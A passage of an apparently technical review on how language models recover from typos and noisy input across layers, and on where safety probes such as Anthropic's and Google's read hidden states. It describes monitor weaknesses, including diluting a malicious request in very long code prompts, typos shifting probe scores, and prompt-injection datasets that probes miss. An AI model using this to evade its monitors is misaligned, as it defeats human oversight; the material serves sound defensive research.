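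The most direct test would keep an implausible sentence the same and change only the text around it, as Gibson and colleagues did with people. In *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025) confirmed that people read more literally when the surrounding text is implausible, using a design that rules out differences in strategy between participants as the explanation. None of the model experiments described here did this with text. Duan and colleagues put each sentence in a separate conversation so that surrounding text could not influence the answer.

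### Does a language model need a model of errors?

Researchers can add a model of errors to a language model and compare the two. Clark, Vigly and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Noisy-Channel Language Processing*, did this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-2 supplied the probability of each intended word, and a separate program supplied the probability of each error, such as a skipped word or a similar-looking substitute. The probability of seeing a particular word is then

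P(seen | context) = Σ P(intended | context) × P(seen | intended)

where the sum runs over all the words the writer might have intended.

The storyteller's "amusing antidote" from the brain-recording experiment can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose GPT-2 gives "anecdote" a probability of 0.5 and "antidote" 0.00002. If writers write "antidote" instead of "anecdote" once in 10,000 times, that error adds 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 to the probability of seeing "antidote", raising it to 0.00007. The probability of "hearse" doesn't rise, because no likely word resembles it.

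Clark and colleagues ran 504 sentences of this kind. When the program tracked 128 hypotheses at once, it assigned recoverable errors such as "antidote" about two to four times the probability that GPT-2 alone did. It did not raise the probability of unrelated words such as "hearse". People's P600 responses to the same sentences followed the same pattern. The program cannot yet handle misspellings that are not words, such as "Crance".

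Clark and colleagues argue that training a model only to predict the next word does not teach it to favour "antidote" over "hearse", unless the training text contains such errors. But large training sets contain many errors, so a model may learn common ones from examples. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B got much better at restoring scrambled words after further training on text with neighbouring letters swapped, while the same amount of training on clean text generally did little.

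Models can recover from damaged input without being trained on it. Garg and Beck's small models did so, but they could often ignore the damaged numbers without representing the noise.

Models may also be poor at distinguishing plausible messages from implausible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found that under some conditions all the models tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave impossible sentences a higher probability than merely unlikely ones more often than chance. For example, they rated "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" as more probable than the same sentence ending in "explorer", apparently because brakes are more closely related to cars. A model with this bias might replace a damaged word with one that is related to the topic but makes no sense in the sentence.

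GPT-4 can fairly be said to have inferred the words in scrambled passages, if inference means using the surviving letters to identify them. There is much less evidence that models weigh how likely each error is. The best behavioural evidence is ChatGPT's treatment of the missing "to", but sensitivity to grammar could also explain that result.

### Wrong repair

Any reader that replaces unlikely text with likelier text will sometimes "correct" text that was right. A fairy tale writer, for example, might write "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and mean that the mother gave the daughter to the candle. In that case, ChatGPT would have misread the sentence 92% of the time.

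Spelling tasks provide clearer cases because researchers can compare each change with a correct version. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), the best model at modernising early English spelling, glm-5.2, was right 97.98% of the time. It still changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter", despite instructions to leave proper names alone. *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes four specialised systems that modernised a line of old Spanish. All four corrected the two old spellings but wrongly changed "Salid", which was already correct. Three wrote "Salí", turning the command "come out" into "I went out".

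*MultiLexNorm++* (2026) classified models' mistakes in standardising informal text, mainly in Asian languages. The most common mistake was choosing the wrong replacement, followed by changing a word that needed no change, then failing to change a word that needed it. This task tells a model to look for things to change, so it may make fewer wrong repairs when it is only answering a question. When asked to, people in Bader and Meng's experiments also made changes that they seemed not to consider in ordinary reading.

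Wrong repair is harder to detect when the model doesn't write out its corrected version. Cai and colleagues asked trivia questions such as "Snoopy is a black and white cat in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?" and told the models to say "wrong" if they noticed an error. Snoopy is a dog, but ChatGPT reported only 13% of errors like this one. It may have silently read "cat" as "dog", or it may have ignored the animal, since "Snoopy" and "Charles Schulz" are enough to answer the question.

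Sometimes a model should keep an unusual spelling even if it recognises the intended word. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that there is no agreed definition of a misspelling, and that a novelist may use dialect spellings to portray a character. In computer code, a variable called "recieve_count" must keep its misspelling everywhere, or the program will stop working. To help with that program, a model has to understand "recieve" as "receive" and still write "recieve". A complete return to the clean state at every position would destroy the information about the original spelling that the model needs.

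## Is there a layer where repair is complete?

If a model fully restored the intended text at some layer, its clean and corrupted runs would match from that layer on. Labiosa and colleagues compared the two runs layer by layer in five models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. In none of them had the corrupted run returned to the clean state by the last layer, and in three the runs drifted further apart with depth. Yet the models answered many of the corrupted questions correctly.

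### Two patterns of divergence

Labiosa and colleagues tested how far errors push the hidden states at each layer, whether restoring the clean states there brings back the right answer, and whether a small trained addition to the layer helps the model cope with errors. If the damage were confined to one place, all three tests should locate it there.

For the first question, they averaged the hidden states over all positions in the clean and corrupted runs, then measured divergence as one minus the cosine similarity between the two averages. Typos often change the number of tokens, so the same position can fall in different words in the two runs. Averaging avoids this mismatch. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, matched GPT-2's hidden states by position and warn that their similarity scores for typos partly reflect the mismatch.

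The test prompts came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows recovery, the share of the initial divergence that has disappeared by the last layer. For example, if divergence falls from 0.05 to 0.02, recovery is 60%.

| Corruption | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, 5% of characters | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
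| Scanning errors, 5% of characters | 60.0% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Spacing errors, 10% of characters | 43.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Wrong capitals, 10% of characters | 47.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech-like errors, 10% of characters | 34.5% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Homophones, 20% of words | 56.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 39.8% |

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, errors cause a large divergence in the early layers, and deeper layers remove some of it. In the other three models, divergence builds up towards the output and hardly any of it disappears, except with homophones. Homophones are correctly spelled words and common mistakes, which may make them easier to repair. Even in the first group, the last layer isn't necessarily the closest to the clean state. Gemma's divergence rises again from about layer 30 and jumps at the end.

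The percentages may count the prompts whose divergence fell, rather than average how far it fell. If they were averages, they should be negative where divergence grew, but the table has no negative numbers. Every figure also corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 200 or 500, as one would expect from a count. The contrast between the two groups would remain, but 40% would then mean that divergence fell on 40% of the prompts.

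### Late divergence grows with model size

The two patterns could simply reflect differences between model families. To reduce that problem, Labiosa and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family. They divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by the average in the shallowest third.

| Family | Parameters | Late divergence relative to early |
|---|---|---|
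| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 4.10 |
| Llama | 1 billion | 2.08 |
| Llama | 8 billion | 5.29 |

The ratio rose with size for all six kinds of corruption. A higher ratio could also come from smaller early divergence. The Qwen figures are better evidence than the Llama figures because the two Llama models belong to different releases. Yang and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models lost much less accuracy when they received words as separate letters. The two studies used different corruptions, but together they suggest that a model family can become more robust while its late divergence grows relative to its early divergence.

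### Correct answers without a return to the clean state

The comparison between Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5 is more direct evidence. Labiosa and colleagues tested both models on three more kinds of typo: inserted characters, swapped characters and adjacent-key errors. They also took the questions each model answered correctly on clean text and counted how many it still answered correctly with typos.

| | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
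|---|---|---|
| Divergence at the last layer | 0.016–0.023 | 0.066–0.105 |
| The same as an angle | 10–12° | 21–26° |
| Correct answers kept | 60–72% | 87–90% |

Llama's results show that a model can behave correctly without returning to the clean state. Llama's few failures are unlikely to account for its high average divergence of 0.08. If its successes averaged only 0.02, the failures would have to average about 0.5.

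It is harder to conclude that Phi-3.5 failed despite being closer to its clean state. Angles may not be directly comparable across models, because one model's states may spread over a wider range of directions than another's. A fair comparison would also need the typical angle between states for unrelated prompts in each model.

Within a model, larger divergence is weakly associated with failure. In Phi-3.5, successes and failures had about the same divergence through layer 14. They began to separate around layer 20, and the gap was largest in layers 28 to 32, at 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most corruptions. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of this size means that a random failure has a larger divergence than a random success only 61–66% of the time.

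A trained probe can detect signs of failure much earlier. Garg and Beck predicted failure from the first layer's hidden state at the last prompt token, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 in the five pretrained models. Using slightly deeper layers improved the predictions little. These results pool lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the probe may partly have measured how damaged the prompt was. Such a probe can be useful, but it doesn't identify a layer where repair succeeds or fails.

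Traces of the damage also remain easy to detect. Garg and Beck trained another probe to distinguish corrupted prompts from clean ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00 from the earliest layers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which a probe had to detect a kind of Korean typo missing from its training data. It still reached an average AUC of 0.905 to 0.943 at the last token. So the last token's state can contain evidence of an error elsewhere in the prompt.

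### What an average over positions hides

Averaging over tokens can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and every clean state is (1, 0). If damage to one token turns its state by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), the average becomes (0.98, 0.02) and the divergence is only 0.0002.

The average can also hide recovery at the last token. If ten of the 50 states stay at (0, 1) but the final state has recovered completely, the divergence is 0.03. That is higher than Phi-3.5's figures above, yet a monitor at the last token would read a clean state. Typos in 5% of characters damage more than a fifth of five-letter words, so a prompt has many error sites that could keep the average high.

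David and colleagues measured how far a typo rotated the hidden state at individual token positions. At the typo itself, the rotation averaged 43 to 56 degrees, with no consistent change from shallow to deep layers in any of their three models. About ten tokens later, the rotation was less than 15% as large at every depth they checked. In these tests, a monitor would get much closer to the clean state by reading a later token than by reading a deeper layer at the typo.

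### Where patching restores the answer

For their second question, Labiosa and colleagues took problems that a model solved on clean text but failed when the text contained errors. They used activation patching on one layer at a time and counted how often this restored the right answer. As a check, they also patched all layers at once, which should restore nearly every answer. They treated a model's results as confirmed only if this check restored at least 80% of the answers.

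They then compared the ranking of layers by divergence with the ranking by patching success. A rank correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings are exact opposites.

| Model | Answers restored by patching all layers | Correlation between divergence and patching success |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
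| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | +0.39 |

In the two models that passed, patching worked best in the layers where the runs differed least. It was most effective in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and in layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. But neighbouring layers have very similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. With three independent points, a perfectly reversed order would occur by chance one time in six.

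The larger Qwen2.5-14B also passed the check, at 85%. Patching a layer in the first or middle third of this model restored a little over 70% of the answers on average, compared with 42% in the last third. The best single layer was near the middle. Patching in random states restored 20.5%, so some of the apparent success may not have come from the clean information.

Early patches should have an advantage even in a model that repairs nothing. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every new token can attend to the prompt's states at every layer. Patching all the prompt's positions at layer 2 also cleans everything the deeper layers compute from them, while patching at layer 30 leaves corrupted states in layers 2 to 29, where new tokens can still read them. In Llama-3-8B, divergence grows with depth while the benefit of patching shrinks, so a negative correlation between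 the two is not surprising.

The Phi-3.5 results are more puzzling. Divergence is reportedly highest in the early layers, where patching also works best, which would normally produce a positive correlation. The results would be consistent if divergence dropped steeply after the first layer or two and then rose slowly, because a rank correlation doesn't depend on the height of the initial spike. In that case, Phi-3.5 would come closest to its clean state well before the last layer.

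### Where a trained correction helps

The third question was whether a model could learn to compensate for errors at a particular depth. Labiosa and colleagues added adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to blocks of about five layers and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained the adapters on damaged maths problems with correct solutions.

Hardly any of the positions helped. In the three models with interpretable results, the best position was always the deepest block, with gains of 0.2 points in Phi-3.5, 0.3 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.1 in Llama-3-8B. The worst blocks in the main test lowered accuracy on damaged problems by 5.3, 7.8 and 6.4 points respectively, and adapting every layer did even more harm. On multiple-choice questions, where the model writes only a short answer, most effects were close to zero.

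The proposed explanation is that an adapter also changes clean inputs, and an early one disturbs every layer after it. Measurements on clean text support this, since earlier adapters caused more total disturbance. Labiosa and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call the layers identified by patching the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, adapters within layers 0 to 9 lowered performance by about 1 point, and the worst block was at layers 10 to 14. A probe only reads the hidden states and does not change the model's computation, so this kind of harm does not apply to monitors.

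### Readable information and used information

Patching tests whether changing a state changes the answer, while a monitor needs a state from which a classifier can extract the right information. A layer can meet either condition without the other. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on split words, for example, many words in Llama-3.2-3B became decodable only at layers where removing them no longer affected the answer.

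*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both mismatches in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions that hold the objects changed the models' count, although a probe could read the count only poorly from those positions. In the last layers, a probe read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect.

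*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model comparing quantities. Changing the hidden state at layer 5 along a direction for magnitude moved the answer about four times as much as changing it along a random direction. Later layers had a geometry that ordered magnitudes more clearly, but they did not affect the comparison. The experiment derived its direction from only 26 data points, so it is weaker evidence than the image study.

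Even within one layer, a probe and the model can rely on different information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into many simpler features. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive.

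Removing small groups of features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model changed 13–27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's reading. A typo could therefore disturb a monitor by shifting features that have little influence on what the model does, and patching experiments that measure only the answer would not detect this.

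### When two correct wordings lead to different answers

A model's answers to two versions of a problem can also diverge when neither version contains an error. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems by changing people's names or rewriting numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". Qwen2.5-7B solved the original but not the new version in 28.8% of pairs, Llama-3-8B in 33.5% and Mistral-7B in 45.1%. Rewriting numbers did more harm than changing names.

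Han and colleagues decoded the model's likeliest next token at each layer and recorded the first layer where the predictions for the two versions differed. In Llama-3-8B, this was layer 13.0 on average when the answer changed from right to wrong and layer 14.7 otherwise. In the other two models, the predictions also diverged about two layers earlier in failures. The difference between failures and stable problems was much larger at the final layer. In Mistral-7B, the distance between the two predictions was about 1.7 times as large for failures at layer 4 and 9.9 times as large at the final layer.

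The stable problems had no clear point of recovery either. The distance between the predictions stayed small overall, but it still increased at roughly half of the layers after the first disagreement, so there was no layer after which it shrank steadily.

Patching individual layers restored 43 of 60 failed answers in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Han and colleagues conclude that failures are localised in Llama and spread out in the others. But deleting the output of a single feed-forward part restored 29 of the 60 answers in Qwen. It would be odd if deleting information helped more than supplying the correct version, so the patches may not have worked properly, perhaps because "$5" and "5 dollars" do not line up token by token. Labiosa and colleagues' check also failed on models from the Qwen and Mistral families.

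### Answers that are wrong halfway through

A monitor can read from too early a layer even if the prompt contains no errors. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found that models often lean towards the wrong answer in their middle layers and correct it in later ones. The main tests used 278 pairs of short texts that differed in a word such as "not", which reversed the correct answer.

For each text, Deng decoded the model's scores for the two possible answers at every layer. The difference between the scores is the margin, and the measure for a pair is

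d(l) = margin(first text, l) − margin(second text, l)

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for the first text and "no" for the second. If the final margins in favour of "yes" are 2 and −3, d is 2 − (−3) = 5. If the margins at a middle layer are 0.5 and 1.5, d is −1, so at that layer the model wrongly favours "yes" more for the second text than for the first. The subtraction cancels any general preference for "yes".

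Deng looked for such reversals between 25% and 90% of the way through the layers, and found them in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Decoding can misrepresent a middle layer, so Deng also moved hidden states from middle layers into a neutral prompt and checked which answer they produced. This confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5, but in Llama-3-8B the reversal on the main task was about thirty times smaller than with simple decoding.

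To test whether the late layers correct these answers, Deng removed the contribution of the last 15% of layers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. The removal changed 11% of answers in the third of pairs with the largest reversals and none in the third with the smallest. On questions about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%. Most answers did not depend on the last layers, but those that had leaned furthest the wrong way were much more likely to.

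The last layer with the wrong preference was on average about a third of the way through Mistral-7B and 55–59% of the way through Qwen2.5-32B. Training also changed this depth. When Deng penalised wrong preferences in the middle layers during fine-tuning, the reversals in two Qwen2.5 models became 67–70% smaller while accuracy stayed almost perfect. Ordinary fine-tuning made the reversals larger. Two versions of a model with the same accuracy can therefore reach their answers at different depths.

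None of this shows that models repair typos in late layers, because Deng tested intact text. In the smallest model, the size of the reversal also had almost no correlation (0.08) with how easily a change to the start of the prompt altered the answer. The reversal still matters for monitors because the leading answer at a middle layer can differ from the model's final answer.

The last layers can also make an answer worse. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than chance, but probes at the word's last token read the correct count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the last prompt token, where the model produces its answer. The final layer then raised the probability of the model's default answer, "1", by about 30%.

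Datta and colleagues say that models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The probe results alone do not establish this, since a probe trained to count letters may do some of the counting itself. But the results show that information can be easier to read before the last layers and away from the last token. A monitor for similar information could therefore lose accuracy by reading from the deepest layer.

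### Comparing measures of completion

The studies used different models and tasks, so their layer numbers are not directly comparable. Even within one model, different measures can give different depths, as they do in Phi-3.5.

| Measure | What it detects | Depth it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable word (Yang and colleagues) | The intended word is readable from a hidden state | Early layers in Gemma-2-9B, but mostly middle to late layers in Llama-3.2-3B |
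| Removing the decoded word (Yang and colleagues) | The answer no longer depends on that word's representation | Soon after the early layers |
| Patching crossover (Garg and Beck) | The error's influence has moved away from the error site | Layers 3–4 of a 10-layer model; varies by task in pretrained models |
| Average divergence (Labiosa and colleagues) | The corrupted run as a whole has returned to the clean state | Not reached by the last layer in any of five models |
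| Patching success (Labiosa and colleagues) | Clean states can still rescue a failed answer | Best in layers 1–8 of Phi-3.5 and layer 1 of Llama-3-8B |
| Gap between successes and failures (Labiosa and colleagues) | Failed prompts have diverged further than successful ones | Layers 28–32 in Phi-3.5 |
| Last wrong preference (Deng) | The model has settled on its final answer | About 34% of the way through Mistral-7B and 55–59% through Qwen2.5-32B |
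| Rotation at each position (David and colleagues) | The state at one token is close to its clean version | No particular layer; about ten tokens after the error |
| Detecting corruption (Garg and Beck) | A probe can still tell that the prompt contained errors | No clean layer found; damage is detectable from the earliest layers |

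## Where do safety monitors take their readings now?

Developers of safety monitors choose reading points that need little compute, give accurate results on test data and stay reliable on very long inputs, rather than looking for points where the model has repaired the text. Their monitors read anywhere from one token at the end of the prompt to every layer at every token.

### Why monitors use hidden states

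A developer could instead have a second language model read every conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the running cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper to run because it reads hidden states that the main model has already computed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe uses so little compute that saving compute is hardly a reason to read one token rather than all of them.

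Slightly larger monitors can also reuse what the model has already computed. In 2025, Anthropic tested several designs, and the best added only about one layer's worth of computation. It detected harmful content slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the model's computation.

### Combining token scores

A monitor that reads several tokens has to combine their scores into one. In the formulas below, s(j) is the probe's score at token j of n, and a(j) is a weight the probe calculates from that token's hidden state.

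| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Final token | s(n) |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s(j) |
| Moving average | highest m(j), where m(j) = α s(j) + (1 − α) m(j−1) and m(0) = 0 |
| Attention | Σ a(j) s(j), where the weights a(j) add up to 1 |
| MultiMax | Σ over heads h of the highest s_h(j) |
| Rolling means | highest value of Σ a(j) s(j) / Σ a(j) within any window of w neighbouring tokens |

The attention rule learns how much weight to give each token. For each token, it calculates q · y(j), where q is a learned vector and y(j) is the output of a small neural network applied to the token's hidden state. Softmax then turns these values into weights. MultiMax uses several scorers, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each. Attention and rolling-means probes usually have several heads too, but the table shows one for simplicity. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5 and w to 10.

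Suppose a malicious message has five tokens with scores 0, 1, 4, 3 and 2, and the monitor raises an alarm above 1.5. The attention weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, MultiMax has one head, and the rolling windows cover two tokens with equal weights. In the next two columns, a disturbance lowers one score by 5. The last column shows a benign message that scored −2 at every token until a disturbance raised the third score to 3.

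| Rule | Malicious, undisturbed | Last score lowered | Third score lowered | Benign, third score raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | 2.0 | −3.0 (missed) | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.0 (missed) | 1.0 (missed) | −1.0 |
| Moving average | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| Attention | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 (missed) | 0.5 |
| MultiMax | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 (false alarm) |
| Rolling means | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

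The disturbance affects the final-token rule only if it reaches the final token. The mean drops by one point wherever the disturbance falls, but it would drop by only 0.01 in a 500-token message. Low scores don't affect MultiMax as long as another token scores highly, so a single falsely high score can trigger it.

The moving average and rolling means happen to get all four cases right. If the disturbance had raised two neighbouring scores in the benign message to 3, both would have given a false alarm. The example also leaves out that a real typo can change the scores of later tokens and the attention weights, and that developers set a separate threshold for each rule.

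### Gemini and very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues compared all of these rules except reading the final token on requests for help with cyberattacks. They read a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained most of the probes on about 3,200 texts, nearly all short. They then hid malicious requests in prompts filled with code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

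| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling means with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

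The mean fails because the code dilutes the request. A malicious request of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even very high scores on those tokens barely move the average. The attention rule can give them more weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still add up. Kramár and colleagues attribute the attention rule's weakness on long inputs to too many alarms, but in these results it raised no alarms on benign long prompts and missed most of the attacks.

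Rules based on a maximum have the opposite problem. They detect the request wherever it is, but a long benign prompt gives hundreds of thousands of chances for a misleadingly high score. With α at 0.5, the moving average gives half its weight to the latest token, so it smooths single spikes only slightly. Rolling means handled both problems better, and Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-mean probe for further tests.

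Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, reducing its misses to 1.3% of long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found a probe that used no long training examples and performed about as well as rolling means.

Probes can also work with a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe clears texts with a low score, flags those with a high score and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. These findings informed the probes Google uses in Gemini.

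A rule can do well on long prompts and badly on typos, or the reverse, because a long prompt adds a lot of irrelevant text but need not change the scores on the malicious request, while a typo changes those scores directly. Averaging missed nearly every long attack in the Gemini tests, yet a probe that averages over the whole message lost only 0.3 points of catch rate in David and colleagues' test with a few typos near the end.

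### Reading every layer of Claude

Anthropic's system also screens all traffic with a probe, but the probe keeps reading while Claude writes its answer, so it can catch requests that look harmless until the model starts to respond. For example, an attacker can scatter a question across several functions in a program and ask the model to reassemble it. A monitor that reads only the prompt, as in the Gemini study, has to recognise the question before the model has written it out.

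The probe joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, so the developers do not have to choose a layer. In tests on about 7,000 conversations from people trying to get past the safeguards, the version using all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Versions using fewer layers did worse. These tests did not isolate the effect of typos, so they do not show whether reading more layers changes a probe's sensitivity to them.

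During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, because otherwise one misleading token could flag an entire conversation. In use, it switches to a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Training also gives the most weight to the passages that the probe scores as most harmful. The label applies to the whole conversation, and a harmful conversation can begin with a harmless greeting, so without this weighting, training would push the probe to score such greetings as harmful.

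Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores for those conversations. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the work, the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23% for the previous version.

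### How developers choose a layer

Developers who read a single layer have no common rule for choosing it. Kramár and colleagues use the middle layer, and David and colleagues use the last. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes its layers as about two thirds of the way through each model, but the one it uses in Llama-3.1-8B is the last layer.

Others choose the layer by testing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tries all 32 layers of a model and takes the earliest one with the highest AUC. Its probe is based on the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. It calculates the AUC by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the probe on part of the training data and tests it on the rest.

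An automatic search can choose a layer that is good for recognising words but not necessarily for recognising harmful meaning. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) looked for harmful instructions in two models that control robots. When the search could choose any layer, it picked the input end of both models, and in one of them it usually picked the token vectors before the first layer had processed them. The AUC there was 0.96 to 1.00, but a classifier based only on which words appeared did just as well.

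*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used a harder test, in which the probe is tested on a dataset left out of its training. It compared five of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, which are numbered from 0 to 31. The table shows accuracy on four of the 17 datasets and on all 17 together. The first four columns are readings at the marker that ends the user's message, and the last is a reading four tokens later, at the end of the prompt.

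| Dataset | Layer 19 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 | Layer 31, end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA: instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 7.4% | 14.2% | 59.9% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| LLMail: instructions hidden in emails | 58.4% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 71.4% | 29.1% |
| InjecAgent: instructions hidden in tool results | 88.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| HarmBench: openly harmful requests | 45.5% | 44.5% | 44.8% | 42.8% | 65.0% |
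| All 17 datasets, weighted by size | 71.6% | 74.2% | 82.3% | 81.8% | 78.9% |

Layer 27 has the highest overall accuracy, but no layer is the most accurate on every dataset. The overall figures also depend heavily on which datasets are largest. BIPIA, with 15,000 of the roughly 105,000 prompts, accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.1 points by which layer 27 beats layer 25. Without BIPIA, all four layers in the table would score between 82% and 86%.

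Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, had the same problem. Its layers 50 and 79 had almost the same overall accuracy, 83.0% and 82.5%, but layer 50 caught only 29% of the InjecAgent attacks, while layer 79 caught 65%. On BIPIA, layer 50 did better by 17 points. A developer who knows which attacks to expect could reasonably choose a different layer than a developer who wants the best average.

Choosing a better layer does not by itself make a probe work on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on the first, middle and last layers and found similar failures at all three. In Gemma-3-4B, moving to unfamiliar data cut accuracy from 94% to 24% at the first layer and from nearly 100% to 38% at the middle layer. The probes had largely learned trigger words and typical instruction patterns. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill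 a Python process".

Some monitors do not read the residual stream. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) reads what the attention parts add at each token and joins these outputs across a block of neighbouring layers, which the researchers chose by testing alternatives. Attention outputs caught 95.5% of their targets on average, compared with 82.3% for feed-forward outputs. The targets are narrow behaviours, such as making a threat or asking for personal information, which an operator combines into rules. For example, a rule against phishing can require that the model is writing content and that the content tells someone to click a link.

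### Reading at fixed template tokens

Chat software wraps each message in template tokens that are the same in every conversation. In Llama-3.1, a marker ends the user's message, and a short header containing the word "assistant" then introduces the reply. The single-token monitors of Fomin and of David and colleagues already read at the end marker, just after the user's text.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) inserts the assistant header again partway through a reply and reads the hidden state there. The insertion is made on a temporary copy of the conversation that reuses the computation so far, and the user never sees the extra tokens. Linear probes at the header distinguished harmful from benign replies with more than 99.5% accuracy and consistently outperformed probes at the last token the model had written. Probes often worked best at the word "assistant" and much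 less well at an inserted line break.

The proposed explanation is that safety training teaches models to refuse at the start of a reply, so the information they need to decide collects in the header. Fomin's results partly fit this. Moving the reading to the end of the header raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. A model would likely prepare to refuse an openly harmful request, but perhaps not an email with a hidden instruction that it has failed to recognise as an attack.

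Developers can also add fixed text for the probe to read. David and Fomin append an instruction after the user's message, apply the probe at the instruction's last token, and then discard the instruction before the model answers. On datasets the probe had not seen, asking Llama-3.1-8B to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 3.6, and adding an unrelated fact about the ocean made almost no difference. The gains were similar in a Gemma model but only about a point or less in a Qwen model.

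David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify matters more than which categories it is given, though asking Llama to classify messages by length lowered the AUC by 1.6 points. Added text also improved probes that combine many tokens in 110 of 120 comparisons, but the best wording depended on the probe.

### Software for selecting positions

A company that serves many users has to find the right hidden state while the model processes several requests at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this. The operator writes a short configuration file naming the layers, the kind of internal state and the token positions to read, such as the last prompt token, the first reply token or every second reply token.

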